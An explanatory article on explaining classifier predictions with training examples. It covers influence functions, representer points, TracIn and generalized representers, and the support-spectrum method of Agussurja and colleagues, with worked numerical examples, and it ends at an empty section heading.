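# Explaining a classifier's decision with training examples ranked from globally important to input-specific

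## Why the same training examples keep turning up as explanations

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs into dogs and fish, or text messages into spam and everything else. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn to sort inputs from training examples that are already labelled. Nobody writes down the rules a network learns, so we can't quote a rule to explain why it labelled a photograph "dog". But we can pick out a few labelled photographs from the training data that support the answer.

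Researchers call this example-based explanation. The survey *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) traces its appeal to psychology, since people routinely learn and argue from examples. It reports that in user studies, similar past cases were generally more convincing than other kinds of explanation. But a convincing explanation can still be wrong, and the survey warns that a person who sees two red, round objects may attribute their similarity to colour when the network used shape.

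A training set may hold fifty thousand images, but an explanation has room for perhaps five, and the hard part is choosing them. The most widely used method tends to rank the same few strange images at the top for many different inputs. Agussurja, Lu and Low (2024) proposed a way around this in *Global-to-Local Support Spectrums for Language Model Explainability*. Understanding either the problem or their proposal requires a little of the arithmetic inside a classifier.

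### What a classifier computes

Many neural classifiers have the same two-part build. The first part, the feature map, can be as deep and complicated as its designers like. It turns an input into a list of numbers, the feature vector f. The second part is a single linear layer, which holds a row of weights W_k and a constant b_k (the bias) for each class k. From these it computes one number per class:

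s_k = W_k · f + b_k

This is the class score, or logit. The dot stands for multiplying the matching entries and adding up the products. The classifier predicts the class with the highest score. Agussurja and colleagues point out that language models built on the Transformer, the standard design for text, fit the same description, with the possible next words or word fragments as the classes.

Suppose a classifier has three classes, blue, red and green, and uses feature vectors of two numbers and no biases. Suppose an input has the feature vector (2, 1).

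| Class | Weights | Class score | Softmax probability | Loss if this were the right label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | (1, 1) | 3 | 87.6% | 0.13 |
| Red | (1, −1) | 1 | 11.8% | 2.13 |
| Green | (−1, 0) | −2 | 0.6% | 5.13 |

The softmax function produces the probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum, so the probabilities are positive and add up to one. The last column is the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. The loss is close to zero for a confident correct answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the weights and the feature map until the average loss over the training examples is low.

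The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the score of one other class. Here blue has a margin of 2 over red and 5 over green. Adding the same amount to all three scores would not change the probabilities, which therefore depend only on the margins.

Blue's margin over red equals (W_blue − W_red) · f. The difference of the two weight rows is (0, 2), so the margin is twice the second feature. The boundary between blue and red is the line where the second feature is zero, and the vector (0, 2) is perpendicular to it. The first feature adds 2 to both scores, so it doesn't affect the choice between them.

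A training example labeled blue at (2, −1) would lie on the wrong side of that line. Its blue score would be 1 and its red score 3, so the network would classify it as red, with a loss of 2.13, sixteen times the loss of a blue example at (2, 1). In *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers*, Nematov, Sacharidis and colleagues (2024) call a training example with high loss a class outlier. Such an example may be mislabeled, ambiguous, or unlike the rest of its class.

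### Three ways of choosing examples

Influence-based methods select the training examples that, if removed or given less weight, would most change the model or its loss on the input. Prototype-based methods select examples that are typical of many others. Nearest-neighbour methods select the training examples closest to the input, usually by comparing feature vectors. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026) still lists the three side by side as ways of grounding a decision in reference cases.

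*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) popularized the influence-based family, which estimates what a model would have predicted without a given training point. The direct way to find out is to delete the point, retrain and compare, but doing this for every training point is impractical for a large network. An influence function instead uses calculus to work out how the trained parameters would shift if the point had a tiny amount of extra weight, then extrapolates from there to removal.

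Koh and Liang checked the estimate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using a simple linear classifier. For one digit that the classifier got wrong, they took the 500 training digits with the largest estimated influence and retrained the classifier without each one in turn. The estimated changes in loss closely matched the actual changes. Nine years later, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek still call influence functions the "de-facto technique" for tracing a prediction to its training data in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026).

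Agussurja and colleagues work mainly with the representer-point method, which is related to the influence function. The method splits a class score into one contribution from each training point and ranks the points by the size of their contributions.

Finding nearest neighbours requires no such machinery, and their labels often match the network's predictions. Yadav and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Behavior of k-NN as an Instance-Based Explanation Method*, measured how often an input's single nearest training example had the label that the network predicted. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the two agreed for 33% of inputs when distances were measured in the first layer tested and for 88% in the last. On MNIST, agreement rose from 96% to 99.8%. Examples that the network treats alike therefore mostly lie close together by the end of the feature map, and the methods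 in the rest of this account all rely on that.

### The same few examples

Influence-based rankings repeat the same examples because part of a training point's influence doesn't depend on the input being explained. In Koh and Liang's formula for a linear model with two classes, the influence of a training point is a product of several factors, one of which is the probability the model gives to the wrong label for that point. In a softmax classifier, the corresponding factor is one minus the probability of the right label. This factor is about 12% for a blue example at (2, 1) and 88% for the misplaced blue example at (2, −1). The misplaced point therefore gets about seven times as much weight for every input, before its similarity to the input is taken into account.

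Deleting an example that the network already classifies confidently changes very little, because hundreds of others support the same answer. A misclassified example still has a large gradient, so deleting it changes the weights more. Another factor in the formula raises the influence of examples that would move the weights in a direction that few other training examples constrain, which also tends to favour unusual examples.

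*RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) gives the clearest account of this repetition. In a two-class problem with a straight boundary, one outlier was the most influential training example for every input in a whole region of the plane. All the inputs outside that region shared just five other high-loss examples. On MNIST, influence functions ranked the same high-loss training digit first for several different test digits.

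The example from text is odder. A network trained to classify surnames by language of origin correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six most influential training examples for that decision, including Tokovoi, Nasikan and Bakai, were all Russian names that the network had misclassified as Japanese. The training set also contained "Gasyukov", which most people would have chosen first as an explanation.

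Other methods have the same problem. Nematov and colleagues trained a classifier to tell dogs from fish, applied four explanation methods to it and found the two training images that each method returned most often. For three of the four methods, these were images that even a person would struggle to classify. One of these three methods, datamodels, trains many models on random subsets of the data and records how the prediction varies. Since datamodels involve actual retraining, better approximations of influence seem unlikely to solve the problem. The fourth method was the correction that Barshan and colleagues had designed to suppress such examples, but it had other drawbacks.

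The finding has held up in newer work. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, compared the ten most influential training images for a test photograph under two methods. A measure based on gradient direction returned visually similar images, while influence functions often returned what looked like outliers or high-loss points. The problem may be worse for language models. *Attribution-Based Compensation Is Incentive-Incompatible for LLMs* (2026) repeats a warning from earlier work that outlying text sequences with large gradients can dominate influence scores, and that the effect is especially severe for text because a sequence's gradient sums over all its tokens, the word fragments a language model reads and writes.

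These rankings can still be correct. A badly labelled digit may well be among the examples whose deletion would change the model most, and finding it is useful to someone cleaning up a dataset. Barshan and colleagues acknowledge this. They object that someone who wants to know why *this* input got *this* label is shown the same odd, misclassified example as the previous person.

A globally important training point matters a great deal to the model as a whole, whatever the input. Under influence-based measures, such points are mostly exceptions rather than typical examples. Barshan and colleagues collected every MNIST training digit that ranked first by influence for at least one of 10,000 test digits. The classifier was right on about 92% of test digits, but its average probability for the digits in this collection was 17%. Prototype-based methods are better suited to finding a typical example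 of a digit, such as a normal-looking 4.

Nearest neighbours have the opposite problem. They are specific to the input by construction, but Poché and colleagues describe them as limited to its close range. Suppose a network reads a scrawled digit as a 4, and the explanation consists of five nearly identical scrawled 4s. The reader learns that the digit resembles some training 4s, but not whether there are many 9s just beyond those five, or which training examples matter to how the model recognises 4s in general. This is why Agussurja and colleagues object that local methods lack the context of the full picture.

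### Two inputs, one top example

Agussurja and colleagues illustrate the problem in two dimensions. Their drawing shows red, green and blue training points on a plane that a trained network has divided into one region per colour. One blue point lies inside the red region, much like the example at (2, −1) above. For each of two inputs that the network classifies as blue, the drawing shades the blue training points by their representer values, with darker shades for higher values. The shading differs a little between the two inputs, but the darkest point for both is the blue one in the red region. Influence functions produce much the same pattern.

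The drawing is slight evidence because two chosen inputs cannot show how often the same training examples recur as explanations. The results of Barshan and colleagues on real data show how often this happens. The drawing does make the fault visible, since two people who ask about two different inputs would both get, as their best explanation, a training example that the network itself misclassifies.

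The three researchers, at the National University of Singapore, published their answer, called support spectrums, in August 2024. The method first keeps only the training points of the predicted class that lie between the input and the other classes, which they call the support set. It picks the globally most important point from that set. It then requires a closer connection to the input, picks again from the points that still qualify, and repeats this with stricter requirements until none are left. The resulting list starts with points important to the whole model and ends with points specific to the input. In the three-colour drawing, the lists for the two inputs start with the same dot but soon differ, each moving towards training points near its own input. Agussurja and colleagues argue that a long list indicates that the training data separate the input well from other classes, and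 a short one that the prediction has little support. They tried the method on handwritten digits and on text from language models. Barshan and colleagues try to keep globally important examples out of the explanation, but support spectrums put them first, so the first entry may well be the least typical one on the list.

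## Splitting a training point's importance into a global and a local part

A support spectrum needs one number for each training point's importance to the whole model and another for its importance to the input being explained. Both come from the representer-point method in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018), which splits a class score into one contribution from each training point. Each contribution is a weight that is the same for every input, multiplied by the similarity between the training point and the input.

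### A class score as a sum over training points

Suppose training minimises the average loss over n training examples plus a penalty λ‖W‖². Here ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of all the weights in the last layer, and λ sets how much that sum counts. Engineers routinely add this L2 penalty to keep weights small. At a stationary point, the slope of the total with respect to every weight is zero. For the weight row of class k this means

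(1/n) Σ_i (∂L_i/∂s_k) f_i + 2λ W_k = 0

where L_i is the loss on training example i, f_i is its feature vector, and ∂L_i/∂s_k is the rate at which the loss changes as the score of class k rises. Solving for the weight row gives

W_k = Σ_i α_ik f_i, with α_ik = −(1/2λn) ∂L_i/∂s_k

So the weight row is itself a weighted sum of the training points' feature vectors. The score of an input with feature vector f is then

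s_k = Σ_i α_ik (f_i · f)

Each term of this sum is a representer value. The weight α_ik is the point's global importance for class k, and the inner product f_i · f is its local importance. The theorem has no bias terms, but a feature that always equals one can replace them.

With softmax and cross-entropy, the derivative is the predicted probability of class k, minus one if k is the correct label. A training point of class c therefore has a weight of (1 − p)/(2λn) in the score of class c, where p is the probability the network gives to c for that point. Points of other classes have negative weights in that score, proportional to the probability the network gives to c for them.

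The factor 1 − p also appears in Koh and Liang's formula, where it favours misclassified examples. Here it reflects a balance between the penalty, which pulls every weight in the layer towards zero, and the training points, each of which counters that pull in proportion to the slope of its own loss. The factor is about fifty times as large for a point on the boundary between two classes as for one that the network classifies correctly with 99% confidence. This is why Agussurja and colleagues complain that such methods favour points very close to decision boundaries as well as outliers.

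A set of twenty training points shows the effect. Nine blue points and one red point lie at (2, 1), and nine red points and one blue point lie at (2, −1). Training with λ at about 0.0096 gives the weight rows (0, 1) for blue and (0, −1) for red. The network assigns a probability of 88% to the right label for the eighteen ordinary points and 12% for the two misplaced ones. The blue score of an input at (2, 1) is 1, which breaks down as follows.

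| Training points | Weight in blue's score | Inner product with (2, 1) | Representer value of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 blue at (2, 1) | 0.31 | 5 | 1.55 | 13.97 |
| 1 blue at (2, −1) | 2.29 | 3 | 6.88 | 6.88 |
| 9 red at (2, −1) | −0.31 | 3 | −0.93 | −8.38 |
| 1 red at (2, 1) | −2.29 | 5 | −11.47 | −11.47 |

Nine blue training points have the same feature vector as the input, yet the top-ranked supporting example is the blue point that the network misclassifies as red. Its representer value is more than four times that of any of the nine. Moving the input to (3, 2) changes the values but not the order. The ordinary blue points outrank the misclassified one only when the input's second feature is more than about one and a half times its first. The table also shows that representer values are poor guides to "shares" of a score, because the score of 1 here is the difference between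 20.85 and 19.85.

Yeh and colleagues call training points with positive values excitatory and those with negative values inhibitory, and they found the inhibitory ones especially useful. In a set of animal photographs, their network misclassified 15 of 181 test images of antelopes, 12 of them as deer. The same four training images were among the most inhibitory for all 12. Each of the four showed an antelope but was labeled as another animal in the picture, such as a zebra or an elephant. This exposed a fault in the data, and it shows that a small group of unusual examples can explain many different inputs.

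### When the decomposition holds

The theorem requires a linear last layer, an L2 penalty on that layer, and weights at a stationary point, which needn't be the best possible solution. The feature map needs no penalty. *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Regularized High-dimensional Models* (2023) extends the theorem to other penalties and calls the two factors "global importance" and "local importance".

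Ordinary training rarely stops exactly at a stationary point, so Yeh and colleagues fine-tune the last layer with a more precise optimiser. For a network already trained without the penalty, they fit a penalised copy of the last layer to reproduce the original network's probabilities. This took less than a minute for a standard image network on CIFAR-10, and the copy's probabilities correlated almost perfectly with the originals.

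The copy is trained to match the original network's probabilities rather than the labels, so a point's weight for class c depends on the gap between the two networks' probabilities for c. A mislabelled point that the original confidently assigns to a class other than its label no longer gets a large weight merely because its label is wrong. Large weights go to the points whose probabilities the penalty changes most. The rule that high-loss points have the largest weights therefore applies only to the version trained on labels.

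Yeh and colleagues used that version to look for wrong labels. They flipped 40% of the labels in a set of photographs of cars and horses, then inspected the examples in order of weight. They found as many wrong labels this way as with influence functions.

### The influence function as a similar product

To derive the influence function, Koh and Liang add a small extra weight ε to the loss on a training point z and let θ stand for all the parameters. The slope of the total loss must still be zero at the new minimum. Differentiating that condition with respect to ε gives

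H (dθ/dε) + ∇L(z) = 0, and so dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The gradient ∇L(z) lists how the loss on z changes with each parameter. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. Removing z amounts to setting ε to −1/n. The derivation assumes a smooth, strictly convex loss and parameters that minimise it. Deep networks break these assumptions, so Koh and Liang replace the loss near the final parameters with a convex approximation.

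Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2023), in *Sample based Explanations via Generalized Representers*, split this expression in the same way as the representer value. For a model with a single output, the chain rule turns the gradient of the loss into a loss derivative times the gradient of the output. The influence of training point i on the output for an input is then

−(∂L_i/∂s_i) × (g_i · H⁻¹ g)

where s_i is the output for the training point, and g_i and g are the gradients of the output at the training point and at the input. The first factor is again large for badly fitted points. What has changed is the similarity, which now has the inverse Hessian in it.

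That can change the ranking substantially. In the twenty-point example, the influence on blue's margin over red is 2.15 for each ordinary blue point and 0.52 for the misplaced one, so the ordinary points now come first. All twenty points have a first feature of 2, and the inverse Hessian gives little weight to what they all have in common. The influence therefore depends mainly on the second feature, on which the misplaced blue point and the input have opposite signs. But the misplaced red point at (2, 1) has an influence of −15.9, by far the largest in magnitude, so a list that ignores signs would still start with a misclassified example.

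Koh and Liang tested both factors by leaving each one out of the formula for a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the loss factor, the formula overestimated the influence of many training digits. Without the inverse Hessian, every training 7 seemed to help the classifier recognize a test 7 and every training 1 seemed to hurt, because pixel values are never negative. In fact, many of the harmful training digits were 7s.

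Influence functions usually measure a training point's effect on the input's loss rather than its score, which adds another factor that depends on the input. This factor shrinks to zero as the network's confidence approaches 100%. Yeh and colleagues found that for more than 300 of 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, every training image had an influence of exactly zero. Influence functions also took an average of 267 seconds to compute per test image, while representer values took a tenth of a second after a one-time fit of seven seconds.

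### Following the training run

*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents TracIn, a method that avoids the Hessian by following the training run. One step of gradient descent on example z moves the parameters by −η∇L(z), where η is the step size. This lowers the loss on another input by roughly η times the inner product of the two loss gradients. The influence of z on that input is the sum of these amounts over every step that used z.

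The ideal version of TracIn assumes that training uses plain gradient descent on one example at a time, an assumption that the survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) calls unrealistic. In practice, TracIn instead sums the products at a few saved checkpoints. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, warns that this may reduce accuracy.

At each checkpoint, a training point's contribution is again a loss derivative times a similarity, here the neural tangent kernel. This kernel is the inner product of the output's gradients at two points, taken with respect to all the network's parameters. Both factors change during training, so the total over checkpoints is generally not one fixed weight times one fixed similarity.

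Eichin, Du and colleagues (2025), in *ExPLAIND*, made this kind of accounting exact for networks trained with AdamW, a widely used optimiser. The final output equals the output before training, plus contributions from each training example at each step, plus a term for weight decay. This holds even if training has not reached a stationary point. The calculation requires an integral over each training step. With 100 points per integral, the reconstruction matched every decision of three small networks, but with ten it matched only 75% of the decisions of a small Transformer that did modular addition. Storing every contribution takes memory proportional to the product of the numbers of steps, parameters, examples and outputs, so in practice people have to sum most of the contributions as they go.

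### Do the axioms force this form?

Representer values and influence functions have the same form despite their different origins, and Tsai and colleagues argue that this is not a coincidence. They prove that if a method's scores satisfy five axioms, each score must equal a weight for the training point times a kernel, a symmetric similarity measure that behaves like an inner product of feature vectors. They call such explanations generalized representers. A sixth axiom, efficiency, ties the scores to the model's output.

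| Axiom | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Self-explanation | A training point with no effect on the output at its own position has no effect anywhere |
| Symmetric zero | Among points that affect themselves, if A has no effect on B, then B has none on A |
| Symmetric cycle | Multiplying the effects around a loop of training points gives the same product in both directions |
| Continuity | A tiny change in the input makes only a tiny change in the scores |
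| Irreducibility | The matrix of effects among any set of training points has a determinant of zero or more |
| Efficiency | The scores for an input add up to the model's output |

The result depends most on the symmetric cycle axiom, which is also the hardest to defend independently. For any three training points A, B and C, the axiom requires the effects of A on B, B on C and C on A to multiply to the same number as the effects of A on C, C on B and B on A. Tsai and colleagues compare it to a conservation law. Any weight times a symmetric similarity satisfies the axiom, because each weight and each similarity occurs once in both products. The axiom comes close to assuming the conclusion, since anyone who doubts that influence is symmetric apart from the weights has the same reason to doubt the axiom.

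Retraining does not guarantee self-explanation. A network retrained without an example might still classify it as before, because similar examples remain, while the decision boundary shifts elsewhere. Continuity is reasonable to expect of scores, but a plain nearest-neighbour list violates it, because an example drops off the list abruptly when another comes closer.

Tsai and colleagues say that the irreducibility axiom serves mainly a mathematical purpose. As written, it is also too strong. For a single training point, the determinant is that point's effect on itself, so the axiom rules out a negative effect, and therefore a negative weight on any point whose kernel value with itself is positive. But the theorem allows negative weights, and inhibitory training points require them. Read strictly, the theorem's claim that every weight-times-kernel method satisfies the axioms holds only when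 no weight is negative.

Representer values satisfy efficiency exactly at a stationary point, while influence functions generally do not. The twenty-point example shows that efficiency guarantees little, since the contributions add up exactly but a misclassified point still ranks first.

More fundamentally, the theorem does not determine a unique weight or kernel. Ridge regression, a linear model with squared error and an L2 penalty, is an example. By the argument of Yeh and colleagues, its prediction is a sum over the training points, where each term is proportional to the error on that point times its plain inner product with the test input. *Traceable Spectral Inference via Influence Functions* (2026), a study of data from the Ariel space mission, writes such a prediction as a sum of the training targets, each multiplied by a similarity to the test input that is adjusted for the other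 training points. Both sums are exact, but a training point that the model fits perfectly has zero weight in the first and may have a large weight in the second.

So a training point is "globally important" only relative to the chosen similarity. *Traceable Spectral Inference* also finds that its values don't show whether a contribution is reliable, and adds a measure that combines a point's influence with its training error. A classifier's representer weights already include that error.

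The axioms also apply to training points individually, not to groups. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) expresses a group's influence as a sum of weighted inner products. Each point's weight in that sum depends on how closely the point aligns with the rest of the group, so a single global weight per point can't represent it.

### Which weights and similarities predict the effect of deletion

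In 2023, Tsai and colleagues used deletion tests to compare three ways of obtaining the global weights. Refit weights come from a penalised copy of the model, final-model weights are the loss derivatives at the end of training, and tracked weights are the sum of the loss derivatives over the training run.

The researchers reduced four datasets to two classes: the digits 1 and 5, aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10, toxic and harmless comments, and world and sports news. They trained small convolutional networks, 50 for each image dataset and 200 for each text dataset. For ten test inputs per network, they used each method to list the training examples that most lowered the prediction score. They then deleted these examples in steps of 2% of the training set, up to 10%, retrained the networks, and averaged the rise in the score. A larger rise meant that the method had found examples that actually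 lowered the score.

Tracked weights did best when the similarity was based on all layers. They scored 3.26 on CIFAR-10, compared with 2.81 for final-model weights and 2.27 for refit weights. On the digits, the scores were 3.52, 2.41 and 1.88, respectively. According to Tsai and colleagues, this is probably because the loss flattens out by the end of training and its derivatives carry less information. An example that the network fit poorly early on and then learned has almost no final-model weight but can have a large tracked weight.

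The choice of similarity also mattered, as the scores for all four datasets show.

| Dataset | Tracked weights, all-layer similarity | Tracked weights, last-layer similarity | Original representer points | TracIn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 3.52 | 3.44 | 2.51 | 4.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3.26 | 2.26 | 1.65 | 2.84 |
| Toxicity | 2.08 | 1.34 | 0.37 | 1.59 |
| AGnews | 2.56 | 2.14 | 0.86 | 2.18 |

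Inner products of last-layer feature vectors worked almost as well as the all-layer similarity on digits but clearly worse on toxic comments, where they scored 1.34 against 2.08. The original representer points, which combine last-layer similarity with refit weights, barely beat random deletion on toxic comments, where random deletion scored 0.15. These results cast doubt on methods that explain text classifiers through the last layer alone.

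The tests are dated, though, because they used three-layer networks with two classes rather than the Transformers behind current language models. They also rewarded methods for finding examples that lower a score, whereas an explanation usually shows examples that support it. A method could therefore do well on the tests and still choose poor supporting examples.

*The Loss Kernel* (2025) adds another similarity measure. It compares two data points by how the model treats them across the many parameter settings that give a low loss, rather than by their positions in one trained network.

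### One list for a whole class

Sui, Wu and Sanner (2021), in *Representer Point Selection via Local Jacobian Expansion*, raised the most serious objection to representer points, which is that the selected examples can describe the class but reveal almost nothing about the particular input. On CIFAR-10, four test images that the network put in the same class received the same three training images as their explanation, in the same order. On film reviews, two unrelated positive reviews had the same top three explanations.

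This happens because a good feature map brings inputs of one class close together. If their feature vectors all lie near the class average, then f_i · f is nearly the same for all of them, and the local part barely changes the ranking of the training points from one input to the next. When Sui and colleagues plotted the ranks for a classifier of horses and cars, they closely followed the global part of the representer value, which depends only on the training point.

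They also found that the list depended on λ. When they explained one test image using four values of λ, from 0.00001 to 0.1, none of the three training images chosen at the lowest value was chosen at the others. The penalised copy exists only to produce the explanation, so it was unclear which model the explanation described.

Their remedy drops the penalty. They move the last layer one small step away from its trained weights, in a direction that raises the loss, and use the Hessian there to work out how each training point would pull it back. Up to a small error, the trained weights W† are then

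W† = W* − (1/n) Σ_i H⁻¹ ∇L_i(W*)

where W* stands for the shifted weights. Each training point's contribution to a class score follows by applying its term of the sum to the input's feature vector. The shifted weights also contribute, but Sui and colleagues divide that part equally among the training points, so it can't affect the ranking. What determines the order is essentially an influence function on the class score, taken one step away from the trained model. Their final formula keeps the appearance of a weight times an inner product only by dividing by a feature vector, so its split into global and local is much looser than the original one.

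The lists became more specific, with the same four test images now receiving different explanations. These explanations barely changed when the researchers varied the step size. In a search for flipped labels among photographs, the new method found about 60 more wrong labels than representer points did after checking 40% of the training data, an improvement of about three percentage points. Its image explanations closely resembled those of influence functions, as the formula would suggest.

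Specific explanations can still be strange. For one positive film review, the training review that the new method ranked first was labeled "positive" but began "I can tell you just how bad this movie is". The inverse Hessian makes badly fitted points less dominant, as it did in the twenty-point example, but they keep their large loss derivatives and can still rank first.

### Extensions to models without labels

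*Interpretable Self-Supervised Learning via Representer Landmarks and Nyström Approximation* (Zarvandi, Timothy and colleagues, 2025) extends the same split to self-supervised models, which learn from unlabelled data and so have no correct label from which to compute 1 − p. The method approximates such a model with a kernel and a limited set of training points, called landmarks. A landmark's global weight is how far its coefficients move when the approximation learns the training objective, and its score for an input is this weight times its kernel similarity to the input. On census data, the method showed that a model had learned demographic proxies for income.

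At this scale, both factors are approximations. In *Certified Approximation for Interpretable Representer Landmarks*, Mukherjee, Verma and colleagues (2026) examined whether the resulting top few examples can be trusted. In a small synthetic test with twelve landmarks, the gap between the fifth and sixth scores was 0.000025. The margin of error that their method assigned to refitting the weights alone was 0.0007, 28 times as large, so a more precise similarity could not have certified that top five. The ranking might still have been stable, but this was not guaranteed. A reader who sees only five examples would not know how close the sixth example's score was to the fifth's.

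All these methods multiply a global weight by a similarity, so a large weight can make up for a weak similarity. Agussurja and colleagues avoid this by keeping the two separate, and they also simplify the global score.

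## The support set: training points between the input and the other classes

Before ranking the candidates, Agussurja and colleagues narrow them down to the support set, a "buffer" of training points between the input and the other classes. The formal definition is simpler and weaker than this description suggests.

### Two support sets and one formula

Let c be the class that the network predicts for the input, whether or not the prediction is correct. For any class k, the support set is

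R(k) = all training points i labelled c for which w_k · (f − f_i) > 0

where f is the input's feature vector and f_i is the training point's. There are two choices for the direction w_k. Setting k = c gives the general support set, with w_c = W_c, the weight row of the predicted class. Choosing a rival class k gives the support set relative to k, with w_k = W_c − W_k.

A training point of class c belongs to the support set if an arrow from that point to the input makes an angle of less than 90 degrees with w_k. Equivalently, the set contains every class-c point on the side that w_k points away from when a flat surface perpendicular to w_k passes through the input. For a relative set, this surface is parallel to the decision boundary between c and k. For the general set, it is parallel to the surface where the class score is zero, which is not a decision boundary because the network compares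 scores with each other, not with zero.

The formula has no bias terms because they cancel:

W_c · (f − f_i) = (W_c · f + b_c) − (W_c · f_i + b_c) = input's class score − training point's class score

(W_c − W_k) · (f − f_i) = input's margin over k − training point's margin over k

So the general support set is the class-c training points with a lower class score than the input, and the set relative to k is those with a smaller margin over k. Dividing the size of either set by the number of training points in the class gives the input's percentile rank, the percentage of the class with a lower score or margin. Agussurja and colleagues don't say this, but it follows directly from their definition. Ties don't count, because the inequality is strict. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, offers this version of the percentile rank under the name "strict".

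### Six blue training points

The earlier three-colour classifier has weights (1, 1) for blue, (1, −1) for red and (−1, 0) for green, and no biases. It classifies the input (2, 1) as blue. Suppose the training data contain six blue points.

| Point | Feature vector | Class score | Margin over red | Margin over green | Distance from input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 5 | 0 |
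| A | (0.5, −0.5) | 0 | −1 | 0.5 | 2.12 |
| B | (−0.2, 1.1) | 0.9 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.20 |
| C | (1, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 | 1.12 |
| D | (2, 0.6) | 2.6 | 1.2 | 4.6 | 0.40 |
| E | (0.5, 2.2) | 2.7 | 4.4 | 3.2 | 1.92 |
| F | (3, 1.2) | 4.2 | 2.4 | 7.2 | 1.02 |

Five of the six points, A to E, have a class score below 3, so they form the general support set. The same five have a margin over green below 5, but only A, C and D have a margin over red below 2. The input therefore ranks above 83% of its class in general and relative to green, but above 50% relative to red.

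Agussurja and colleagues interpret a large support set as a sign that the model can easily distinguish the input from other classes. By that interpretation, the input is less well separated from red than from green. The general set does not show this. It includes B and E because their low first features put them close to green, although both are farther from red than the input is.

The percentages are easier to compare than the raw margins of 2 and 5, which aren't on a common scale because they depend on the lengths of the weight differences. But a percentage only ranks the input against its own class. If A, C and D were the only blue training points, the same input with the same margin of 2 would rank above all of them, and its support set relative to red would contain the whole class. Whether the size of the set tracks the network's errors has to be tested separately.

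### "Between" in one direction only

Membership of a support set depends on a single number per training point, so a member can be far from the input. B is the farthest of the six points but belongs to the general set, while F is the second nearest and belongs to none of the three support sets. A blue training point at (100, 0.9) would have a margin over red of 1.8, so it would count as lying "between" the input and red despite being 98 units from the input. In a 512-dimensional feature space, the definition restricts a point's position along only one direction.

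Explaining a decision with a case nearer the boundary is an idea about twenty years older than support spectrums, though earlier researchers usually defined such cases more strictly. Doyle, Cunningham and colleagues argued in *Explanation oriented retrieval* (2004) that cases between the input and the class boundary are more convincing than the nearest neighbour. In *Knowledge Lite Explanation Oriented Retrieval* (2005), Bridge and Cummins give the example of a friend who tells you that you are too drunk to drive. Her best precedent is someone much like you who had drunk less and was still over the limit. They report that an expert in the 2004 work preferred such a case to the nearest neighbour in eight out of nine comparisons. In the ninth, the nearest neighbour was identical to the input.

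The drink-driving argument works because the two people are similar in every respect except how much they drank. A comparison with someone who had drunk less but weighed half as much would prove little. *Informative Semi-Factuals for XAI* (Aryal and Keane, 2026) makes this condition explicit for "even if" explanations, also called semi-factuals. The example must have the same predicted class as the input, differ from it on one key feature and stay close to it on all the others. In the paper's loan example, a customer who borrowed $20,000 learns that the bank would have accepted a request for $65,000 at the same credit score. Members of a support set don't have to meet this closeness condition, so they don't automatically justify this kind of argument.

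### Misclassified points and missing rivals

The definition also sets no lower limit on a training point's margin. The margin must be smaller than the input's, but it can be negative, which means the point lies beyond the boundary. Point A, for example, is labelled blue, but the network classifies it as red because its red score is 1 and its blue score is 0.

An input that the network classifies as blue has a positive margin over red, while a blue training point on the red side of the boundary has a negative one. The support set relative to red therefore includes every such training point, for every input classified as blue. The general set is not guaranteed to include these points, but it often does because their blue scores are often low. So restricting the candidates to a support set does not remove the outliers that dominate influence-based rankings.

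According to the survey *"Even if" Explanations* (Aryal and Keane, 2023), Doyle and colleagues argued in older research that cases often become less convincing as they approach the boundary, because they are more likely to be outliers in their class.

Training points of the rival class affect the support set only through the weights, which training has already fixed. Other methods use these points directly. For example, the trust score, which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018) proposed in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, measures how far a classifier agrees with a modified nearest-neighbour classifier. *MACEst* (2021) explains that the score compares the input's distances to its nearest neighbours in the predicted class and in the other classes, and that a score of 2 means the input is twice as close to the predicted class. A group of red training points right beside the input would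 normally lower its trust score, but would leave every support set unchanged if the weights were held fixed.

Bridge and Cummins also start from a rival, the nearest case of another class, and then apply one of three definitions of "between". The loosest, Sim-Miss, picks the case of the predicted class that is closest to the rival. Global-Sim adds the condition that this case must be closer to the input than the rival is. Attr-Sim checks that condition one attribute at a time and favours the cases that meet it on the most attributes.

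Suppose the nearest red training point to the input is at (2, −1). By straight-line distance, Sim-Miss picks A, which is 1.58 from the red point, slightly closer than D at 1.60. Global-Sim rejects A because A is farther from the input (2.12) than the red point is (2), so it picks D. The support set relative to red contains both A and D.

The stricter condition did not produce more convincing explanations when Bridge and Cummins tested it. They recorded the weight, sex, drinking and meals of 127 people in Dublin pubs, and their breathalyser results, then asked 30 staff and students to choose the more convincing explanation in each pair. Each method appeared in 90 comparisons. Sim-Miss won 61, Attr-Sim 57, Global-Sim 36 and the 2004 method 14. Global-Sim also failed to find a suitable case for 41% of inputs, compared with 20% for Sim-Miss. This gives some support to a loose definition, but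 the cases had only five attributes, so an example could be irrelevant in far fewer ways than in a network's feature space.

Using a training point from another class has its own weakness, since the nearest one may lie on the wrong side of the boundary. Bridge and Cummins had to add a rule to skip such points. A support set needs no such rule for points from other classes, but it does not exclude points from the predicted class that lie on the wrong side.

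### The general set depends on more than the predictions

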